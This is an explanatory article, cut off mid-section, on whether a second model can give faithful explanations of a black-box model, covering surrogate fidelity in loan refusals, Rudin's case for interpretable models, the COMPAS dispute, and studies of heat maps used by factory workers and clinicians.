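# Can one model give trustworthy explanations of another? Systems in which a second model explains and confirms a first

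## How a two-model explanation system works

In a two-model explanation system, one model makes a prediction or decision and a second model explains it. For example, a bank feeds an applicant's income, debts, payment history and hundreds of other facts into a machine-learning model, which rejects her application. Nobody at the bank can follow the calculation, so the bank runs a second, much simpler model to produce a short list of reasons, such as two missed card payments and high debts for her income. The bank copies this list into its letter to her. But the simpler model took no part in the decision, so its list may not match how the first model reached it.

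The difference matters legally. Regulation B requires lenders in the United States to give refused applicants specific reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

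A lender that refuses credit must give its actual reason, not one that is merely close. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discussed a mortgage that a bank had refused because it could not tell whether the applicant's income would continue. "Insufficient income" would have been the wrong reason to give, since the income was sufficient at the time, so the journal suggested wording about its continuation or stability. A bank that uses a model it cannot read does not know its own reason, and the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with that situation. According to an endnote, explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, and lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less readable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the duty to give the actual reasons comes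 from Regulation B, and the journal's July 2026 answer about the mortgage still relies on it.

### The primary model and the explainer

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) describes the same arrangement in medicine. A "primary AI" recommends a treatment, and a "secondary AI" then generates material that someone can use to construct an explanation. The model that makes the decision is the *primary model*, and the model that explains that decision is the *explainer*. The primary model is usually a *black box*. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses this term for a model that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. The explainer produces a *post hoc explanation*, meaning one made after the decision by something other than the primary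 model.

A common kind of explainer is a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the primary model's outputs. To build one for the bank, an analyst runs a few thousand applications through the primary model, records whether it approves or refuses each one, and trains a simple model to predict those decisions. The training data need not show who repaid, because the surrogate only learns what the primary model would do. The surrogate must be *interpretable*, meaning that people can follow how it reaches each output. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, if-then rules and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) as the recognised types. They also note that outsiders generally do not know what data the primary model was trained on, so the analyst often has to work without it.

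Some surrogates cover the whole primary model, so that one short decision tree approximates every lending decision the bank makes. These surrogates produce general statements about borrowers, such as Rudin's example that the black box rates people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default on a new loan.

Other explanations cover only a set of similar cases. A *local explanation* is meant to hold for one applicant and for cases close to hers. The well-known method LIME fits a small linear model to these cases. A *cluster explanation* comes from a model fitted to a group of similar applicants, and everyone in the group receives the same explanation.

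An explainer can also present a past case instead of a formula. In the version Muralidharan and colleagues describe, the system groups the training data by the factors that contributed to a recommendation, and the explainer presents a representative member of the matching group for comparison. A loan applicant, for example, would see a file similar to her own and its outcome.

Some explainers write text. For example, a system by Akata and others writes a sentence explaining why the bird in a photograph is a Western Grebe, by matching general information about the species to a description of the image. There is no reason to think that the image classifier relied on the features the sentence mentions. Some newer text explainers start from another model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, rather than its outputs.

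### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

The usual score for an explainer is *fidelity*, the share of cases on which its output matches the primary model's. Guidotti and colleagues compute it exactly as one computes accuracy, with the primary model's output in the place of the right answer. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, write it as

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

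where B is the black box, E is the explainer, the sum runs over N cases, and L measures how well the two outputs agree. If L is 1 when the outputs are the same and 0 when they differ, the formula gives the share of matching cases. A fidelity figure always belongs to a particular set of cases. Change the set and the figure can change a great deal.

*Accuracy* is how often a model's outputs match the truth, and high fidelity does not guarantee it. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the actual costs, the surrogate scored only 0.67, while the network scored 0.87. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, so the surrogate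 predicted costs less well than an equally simple model. Someone who read the surrogate's weights as facts about what makes insurance expensive would be misled, even though they describe the network well.

*Faithfulness* means that the explanation names what actually produced the primary model's output. Suppose the bank's model uses only missed payments, and most applicants who miss payments also have high card balances. An explainer that uses only the balances will match most of the refusals but always give the wrong cause. An applicant who believes it will pay down her card, and the bank will refuse her again. Rudin makes the general point that a surrogate can perform almost identically to a black box and still "use completely different features".

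In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and measured agreement on outputs separately from agreement on causes. For each pair of models, they correlated how strongly the two leaned towards yes or no. They then removed the sentences of each prompt one at a time and correlated how far each removal shifted the answer. The median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the shifts. Some of that gap comes from easy agreement on answers, since it narrowed when they analysed questions whose correct answer was yes separately from those whose correct answer was no, and reversed where both models answered correctly. None of these models was built to imitate another, so a surrogate built to do so might do better or worse.

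The vocabulary is not settled. Muralidharan and colleagues use "high-fidelity" only for explainers that emulate how the primary model actually reached its result, a property most of the technical literature would call faithfulness.

### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose the bank's primary model processes 1,000 applications and refuses 300 of them. The explainer makes the same decision on 250 of the refusals and 680 of the 700 approvals.

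| | Explainer refuses | Explainer approves | Total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model refuses | 250 | 50 | 300 | 83% |
| Primary model approves | 20 | 680 | 700 | 97% |
| All applicants | 270 | 730 | 1,000 | 93% |

Overall fidelity is (250 + 680) / 1,000, or 93%, but among refused applicants it is 250 / 300, or about 83%. The bank owes reasons to the applicants it refuses, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The 93% mostly reflects how well the explainer handles approved applicants, who won't receive explanations.

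For 50 people, one in six of those refused, the primary model outputs a refusal but the explainer outputs an approval. The explainer can still rank the facts that counted against each of them. But even in the explainer, those facts are not enough to produce a refusal, and the letter would not show this.

The overall figure is also easy to inflate. An explainer that predicts approval for every applicant matches all 700 approvals and scores 70%, but reproduces none of the refusals. If the bank refused only 50 applicants in 1,000, the same explainer would score 95%. One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each outcome. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this approach for data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other.

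Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups of people. Balagopalan and colleagues compared fidelity by sex or race on four datasets covering income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average.

The table in the loan example doesn't show how accurate the explainer is. Suppose the primary model is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants. The two models disagree on 70, and since there are only two possible outputs, exactly one model is right in each of those cases. The explainer could therefore be right about as few as 730 applicants or as many as 870. A real bank would struggle to find out the true number, because applicants who were refused a loan never had the chance to repay it. The table also doesn't show whether the explainer is faithful. The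 explainer reproduces the outcome for 250 of the refused applicants, but it may have reached any of those outcomes from the wrong facts.

### Explaining a prediction and confirming it

People also use a second model for a different job, which is to check whether the first one is right. To explain the refusal is to give the reasons why the model refused. *Confirmation* is evidence from a second model that raises the probability that a prediction is correct, here that this applicant really would have defaulted. (A second model can also supply evidence that an explanation is correct, which is a further task again.)

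A faithful explanation can even be a reason to doubt the prediction. Guidotti and colleagues retell the case of an image classifier that labelled animals as wolves solely because there was snow in the background. An explainer that points to the snow is entirely faithful, and anyone who sees its output should trust the label "wolf" less. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) report in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that critics of medical AI make the same distinction, arguing that explaining how a model arrived at its output does not show that a doctor ought to accept the output as true. They add, fairly, that this limits explanations of every kind, not only post hoc ones.

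A surrogate's agreement with the primary model is little evidence that the decision about the applicant was right. The analyst trained the surrogate to agree with the primary model, so it would probably agree whether the refusal was sound or mistaken. A model trained separately on records of who repaid could be a better check, provided it does not share the primary model's errors. The two set-ups look similar from the outside because in both, two models give the same answer about the same person.

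### What "trustworthy" could mean

An explanation can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. The applicant probably cares first about whether the letter names the real causes, meaning that the output would have been different without the missed payments. An explanation might also hold for most people who resemble her but not for her. The bank needs to know whether it will hold on new data, such as next year's applicants, because the analyst fitted and tested the explainer on last year's. Trust also depends on whether the explanation helps people decide, for example by showing the applicant a change that would get her the loan or helping a loan officer notice a refusal that should be overturned. A rough explanation may still be useful for this, while a perfectly faithful one may include so many factors that nobody can act on it.

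Researchers hold three broad, competing views on how much of this a second model can deliver. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation that only approximates the primary model can still improve doctors' understanding of it and the accuracy of their decisions. The third view is that trust should come from something other than an explanation of how the model works. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo (2022) suggests severe testing of both models, while in *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend the goal of showing that the decision itself is justifiable.

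## The view that black boxes should be replaced, not explained

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole, loans and medical treatment. She argues for replacing the black boxes with interpretable models, whose explanations are the calculations they actually perform.

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue against the same practice in medicine. They share most of Rudin's criticisms, but they would mostly keep the black boxes and test them rather than replace them.

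### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that if the bank's surrogate gave the same output as the primary model for every possible applicant, the bank could discard the primary model and decide loans with the surrogate, which people can read. So if the bank needs its black box, the surrogate must differ from it for some applicants. An applicant who sees only her own letter can't tell whether she is one of them. Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people then can't trust the explanations or the black box.

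The applicant can't tell whether the two models disagree about her application, but the bank can, by running both and comparing the outputs. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the bank could find all 50 people whom the primary model refused and the surrogate approved. It could withhold the surrogate's reasons from them, but it would still owe them reasons of some kind.

The comparison would not reveal a surrogate that reaches the right output from the wrong facts. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested after leaving prison. Such models generally use age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the American data Rudin has worked with. A surrogate could therefore reproduce many of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", even if the primary model has no information about race. The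 two outputs would match, and the defendant would wrongly believe that the model had used race.

### Incomplete explanations can still be true

An explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still contain no false statement, so being simpler than the model doesn't make it wrong. Rudin gives the example of telling an applicant that she would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by lowering the debt figure by $1,000 and running the primary model again. If the output changes to an approval, the statement is true, even if it reveals little about the rest of the model.

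Rudin objects to these *counterfactual explanations* for a different reason. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person and depend on facts outside the database. Paying off $1,000 might be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. This makes the explanation less useful, but it doesn't make it false.

A large decision tree is another counterexample. A tree with thousands of branches is too big for anyone to read, but each applicant follows only one path through it, perhaps five conditions long. Those conditions are exactly what produced her decision, but they could not replace the tree. Rudin acknowledges that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. The example shows that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to one decision without being equal to the whole model, although here the explanation comes from the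 deciding model itself rather than a second model.

The argument that explanations must be wrong therefore applies to explainers that make their own predictions, as surrogates do. Rudin also objects to explanations that are correct but leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both maps may accurately show which parts mattered, but neither explains why the classifier chose one label over the other. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see how similar the maps for other labels are.

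### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main real-world example of a misleading explainer concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the exact calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, for racial bias.

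ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes one of the tests, which used a second model, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression estimated the chance of a medium or high score instead of a low one, based on race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with the other factors held equal.

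The coefficients show where the 45% comes from. A logistic regression adds up its coefficients to get a number z, then converts z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not arrested again, z is the constant, −1.526, which gives a probability of 17.9%. For a Black man with the same record, the regression adds 0.477, so z is −1.049 and the probability is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. The ratio depends on the starting probability and falls to about 1.26 if both men have five prior offences.

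Rudin treats this regression as a surrogate for COMPAS, and objects that ProPublica mistook a feature of the surrogate for a feature of the score. ProPublica was more careful than this suggests. It wrote that race was "quite predictive" of a higher score, and told readers that race is not one of the 137 questions behind Northpointe's scores. Still, it called the software biased against Black people in its headline, and the regression was part of its evidence.

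In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) repeated the regression on slightly different data and also found a large coefficient for race. They think the coefficient may come from how ProPublica handled age. ProPublica sorted defendants into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone in a band alike, but COMPAS scores seem to fall with age within each band.

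Rudin and colleagues estimated how age affects the score by plotting defendants' raw scores against their ages and tracing the bottom edge of the points. People along this edge often had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their score. The edge bends, although the formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners counts every year of age the same, which would make it straight. The general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. On these estimates, a 26-year-old scores about 0.78 points higher than a 44-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression puts them in the same age band. Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white defendants, as Rudin and colleagues noted in a 2018 preprint of the paper. A regression that groups ages this way can therefore attribute some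 of the effect of youth to race.

They then subtracted the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference. With a random forest, a standard method, it reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

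This undermines ProPublica's inference without proving the opposite. Adding race reduced the error in all eight of their comparisons, though only by 2% or 3%. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they expected to correlate strongly with race. They admit that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. Their age curve is itself a second model of a black box, so it is open to the same kind of doubt as ProPublica's regression. This rather supports Rudin's complaint about secret models, since outsiders can only compare one approximation with another.

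Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description, not a technical one. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the guide prints an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it at face value, as they themselves had.

ProPublica's other main finding does not depend on a second model. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). These figures are counts, so a flaw in the regression does not affect them. Rudin and colleagues reject them as evidence of bias because they do not account for age or criminal history. They found that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by the same measure.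 Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. This part of the dispute is about what fairness requires, not whether an explanation is faithful.

COMPAS is a good example of how a model that predicts a score well can point to a feature the score may not use, but it is a weaker argument for replacing complex models. Mayo observes in *The AI/ML Wars* that many of Rudin's examples are black boxes because a company keeps them secret, not because they are complicated. Rudin agrees that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if Northpointe published it. Publication would have settled how the score uses age and race, without a new kind of model.

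### Two models to maintain

A second model also makes more work. Rudin points out that the analyst has two models to troubleshoot. If the bank's letter gives a strange reason, the fault may lie in the primary model, the surrogate or the applicant's data. Whenever the bank retrains the primary model, it must also refit and retest the surrogate. Medical systems can be even harder to troubleshoot because, according to Babic, Gerke and colleagues, many of them chain together several components that may each be a black box, and someone investigating a mistake would have to piece together a partial explanation of each.

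Rudin also worries about typing errors in complicated models. If a score needs 130 entries and clerks get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. This overstates the problem for COMPAS because, as equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* points out, most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them, which lowers the chance of an error to about 23%.

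Such errors are hard to correct when the calculation is secret. In their preprint, Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that it had affected his score. He could have calculated the effect himself from a published formula, whereas a surrogate could only have estimated it.

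Even on Rudin's account, the extra model is sometimes worth using. She discusses a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed this. So a second model can help developers find a fault, even if it is too rough to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.

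### The charge of "ersatz" understanding

Babic and colleagues worry more about how explanations affect their readers. A doctor who reads an unfaithful explanation may think she understands the black box when she does not. They call this "ersatz understanding".

They give several reasons to expect it. People tend to combine partial explanations with what they already believe into a story, and a simple story makes them overconfident. A developer also can't guarantee that the explanation for the next patient will make sense to the doctor. Explanations can also be unstable. If a few pixels of a scan change, the explainer may give a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. This instability would rightly make a doctor doubt the system, but a doctor who saw only a single scan wouldn't notice it.

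These are reasonable fears, but Babic and colleagues do not report an experiment in which explanations misled doctors. They rely on general findings about human judgement and on the history of treatments that doctors believed in and later abandoned. How often real explainers mislead doctors is an empirical question, and Hatherley and colleagues expect explanations to do more good than these fears suggest. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses. Researchers go on to test their hypotheses, so they should soon discard misleading ones.

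### How accurate interpretable models are

Rudin's remedy depends on whether interpretable models predict well enough. Her main example is a rule list for the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it by searching for the rule list that minimises

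(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

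Rudin reports that the rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but COMPAS is not very accurate. In ProPublica's data, it correctly predicted the outcome for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Rudin adds that more complex machine-learning methods do no better, which may simply mean that nobody can predict reoffending well from such records. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use the COMPAS data to demonstrate good performance without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

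Credit scoring is a more relevant test for the bank. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. Her team also found little difference between algorithms when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model helped the team find errors in the data and improve its predictions by more than that.

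Rudin gives a technical reason why this might happen often. On many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and she calls these the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. The argument needs only limited data that many models fit about equally well. Rudin explicitly declines to appeal to the simplicity of nature, although Mayo reads her argument that way.

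But if many equally accurate models exist, they may disagree about a particular applicant. The bank could give her the true reasons why its interpretable model refused her, even though an equally accurate interpretable model would have approved her. Her letter would be faithful, but it would not show that the refusal was justified.

Rudin and Carlson (2019) went further in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, claiming that one can nearly always find an accurate interpretable model, even in place of a deep neural network. But an interpretable model can be less accurate, even on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like loan records). In Eshbaugh's 2025 insurance experiment, the linear model trained directly on the costs predicted them less accurately than the neural network did. A short decision tree or a more flexible additive model might have matched the network, and one dataset isn't enough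 to tell how common such gaps are. A bank would have to train both kinds of model on its own records and compare them.

A readable model can also be a bad one. Mayo recalls a Duke University model for choosing chemotherapy for breast cancer patients. Doctors were using it before anyone had properly validated it, and its developers had left out data that did not fit. The model was probably not a black box in the usual sense, but that did not protect the patients. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the related point that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong black box.

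Images are harder, because people couldn't make sense of a short list of rules about pixels. Rudin's group works on networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To classify a bird, such a network might match its head, throat and feathers to typical examples from a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities to choose the species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they started from. The matches determine the prediction, so the explanation is not post hoc, and it offers more than a saliency map. But it offers much less than a rule list, because the network also learns its own measure of similarity. A user can see that it matched two throats without knowing what made them similar.

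None of this extends to large language models, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can write and answer questions nearly as well. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule could affect a bank that scores loan applications, but language models would still need to be explained or tested.

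### Where Babic and colleagues disagree with the remedy

Babic and colleagues accept that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data, such as a small set of patient records. But much of medical AI works on scans, genetic sequences and heart traces, where they expect simple models to be less accurate. For example, they would use a neural network that detects more than 15 types of irregular heartbeat if it made fewer mistakes than a readable model. They would rely on evidence such as clinical trials, much as doctors prescribe approved drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work. They also oppose requiring an explanation for every medical black box, because developers might then avoid the most accurate models for being hard to approximate.

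Babic and colleagues side with Rudin when a model decides who gets something scarce. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to choose which patients get one, the patients who miss out have a claim to know the rules in advance. Babic and colleagues would therefore choose an interpretable model for this decision, even if it were less accurate.

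## The view that an approximate explanation can still be useful

Babic and colleagues would mostly keep medical black boxes but drop the explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2026, journal version) argues for keeping both. It holds that black boxes cause several separate problems, and that a technique that eases some of them is worth having even if it solves none completely.

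### How an imperfect explanation could help a doctor

Suppose a model predicts that a patient is at high risk of kidney failure. Her doctor may not know how the model calculated this but still be able to tell that the predicted risk would drop if one blood test came back normal. This is roughly what Hatherley and colleagues mean by functional understanding. It helps the doctor decide how much weight to give the prediction and tell the patient how the prediction affected the advice.

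Explanations might also make doctors more accurate by leading them to accept more of a model's correct outputs and reject more of its mistakes. This would benefit patients regardless of how the model reached those outputs. Explanations can also help a doctor justify a decision. Since explaining an output doesn't prove it right, Hatherley and colleagues would combine the explanation with figures on the system's reliability and with what Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations", such as why the company deserves trust and what it did to avoid bias.

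They also compare explainers with human experts. A doctor's account of her own judgement often doesn't match the process that produced it, and may be biased or overconfident, yet other people rely on it. Hatherley and colleagues ask why a second model should meet a higher standard. The comparison shows that an explanation can be useful without replicating the reasoning behind a decision, but not that any particular explainer is as useful as a doctor. Patients can ask a doctor further questions, and colleagues know how her past judgements turned out, whereas a newly fitted surrogate has no such record.

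One of their own examples limits the argument. A manager says there is no money to upgrade the company's computers, but really rejects the upgrade because it would affect the manager's own role. There is in fact no money, so the justification is a good one. But if the staff find the money, the manager will refuse again. The loan applicant who pays down her card because of an unfaithful letter is in the same position as the staff. A justification that played no part in the model's calculation can still give a doctor good grounds to treat a patient, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to change the model's output.

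### False models in science

Scientists often understand the world through models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that never attract each other. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the law is off by about half a percent at atmospheric pressure and by more than a fifth at fifty times that pressure. Engineers still use it because they know when the error becomes too large to ignore. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who argues that the tools people use to understand black boxes need not represent them truthfully either.

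Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a surrogate can help people understand the primary model even if it misrepresents how that model works. He says that scientific models also misrepresent what they model and still give people a genuine understanding of it. He is replying to critics who say that a surrogate only rationalises the primary model's outputs, because the two work in completely different ways.

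Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), agrees that falsehood alone doesn't make an explanation bad. But scientists introduce distortions deliberately and for a purpose, and she proposes holding explainers to the same standard, to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. She judges that neither the leading methods for ranking a model's inputs by importance nor counterfactual explanations meet this standard yet, although she suggests remedies.

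A distortion that is harmless to one reader can harm another. Suppose the bank's primary model deducts nothing for an applicant's first missed payment, 40 points for the second, and nothing for any after that. If an analyst fits a straight line to applicants spread evenly from zero to four missed payments, the best-fitting line deducts 12 points for each missed payment.

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
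|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the primary model takes off | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Points the surrogate takes off | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |

A loan officer can use the surrogate to find out correctly whether missed payments count against applicants, but it can mislead an applicant about how much correcting her record would help. Suppose an applicant has four missed payments on record, one of which the bank recorded by mistake. The surrogate predicts that correcting the mistake would gain her 12 points, but it would gain her nothing. If she had only two missed payments on record, the surrogate would still predict a gain of 12 points when the real gain was 40, and she might not bother to correct the mistake.

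So to defend its surrogate as an idealisation, the bank would have to know where the surrogate goes wrong and show that those errors don't matter for the reader's purpose. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) defend medical explanations on a similar condition in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*. They argue that every technology fails in some ways, and that an explainer can still be useful if people know how it fails and how to counter the effects. An overall fidelity score can't meet this condition, because it doesn't show which cases the errors affect.

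### Heat maps for radiologists and factory workers

Whether the errors matter also depends on how people use explanations, which researchers can test. Hatherley and colleagues take their main evidence on accuracy from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two randomised experiments. All participants saw an AI score for each image, and one group in each experiment also saw a saliency map, or heat map.

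In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rate on images with a fault or lesion and the success rate on images without one.

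| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs they followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs they overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher with heat maps for the factory workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 points higher for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). With heat maps, the workers followed more of the correct outputs and overruled more of the wrong ones, while the radiologists followed more of both the correct and the wrong outputs. Hatherley and colleagues quote Senoner and colleagues' general statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions and apply it to clinicians, but it holds only for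 the factory workers.

Both groups of radiologists detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from healthy patients. The balanced accuracy implies that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays without heat maps and 77% with them, or about four fewer false alarms among 43 images. This is a real benefit, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan. But it came from radiologists agreeing more often with a model that was usually right, and they got no better at catching its mistakes.

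The figures for wrong outputs also come from very few images. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about five images in each experiment, missing two defects or lesions and raising three false alarms. Radiologists overruled an average of about 2.5 of the five wrong outputs with heat maps, compared with 2.9 without them. That difference is weak evidence about whether heat maps help or hinder radiologists in catching the AI's errors.

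The factory result is good evidence for Hatherley and colleagues' general point. The heat maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so a worker could look at that spot and see whether a component was missing. People recruited online, who had no factory experience, improved almost as much (6.3 points). The map's faithfulness to the AI's calculation hardly matters for this purpose, because the worker can check the board directly.

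### When the model is systematically wrong

An explanation would be especially valuable if it exposed a model that relies on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations do this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

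Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

| | Without explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, change from the 73.0% baseline | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, change from the baseline | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

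With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 (the figures in the table differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The true effect could be slightly harmful, or it could reverse more than half of the drop in accuracy that the biased model caused, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against bias. But clinicians who saw the heat maps were still much less accurate than they had been without AI.

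The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a predictor of pneumonia, so it gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of the disease. Its heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, whose density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

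The heat map correctly showed what the model was using, so clinicians can miss a serious fault even when an explanation is faithful. This is a problem for Rudin as well as for Hatherley and colleagues, because a doctor might also overlook a bad reason in an interpretable model. However, a written rule such as "aged 80 or over: pneumonia" would be much easier to spot than colour over a collarbone.

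Cinà and colleagues argue that predictions from images are difficult to explain because a pixel means nothing by itself. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney or responded to something else in the same place. By contrast, each entry in a patient record has a clear meaning, so if an explainer picks out a patient's weight and glucose level, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Anyone who reads "priest's visit" in a list of reasons can see that the model may go wrong in a hospital with different religious customs.

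### Predicting what a model will do

Hatherley and colleagues base their claim about functional understanding on *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021). Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and another 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. Some saw no explanation. Others saw how important each factor was to the model overall, how much each factor contributed to the prediction in that case, similar past cases, or a change that would have reversed the prediction. Afterwards, everyone answered questions testing their understanding of the model.

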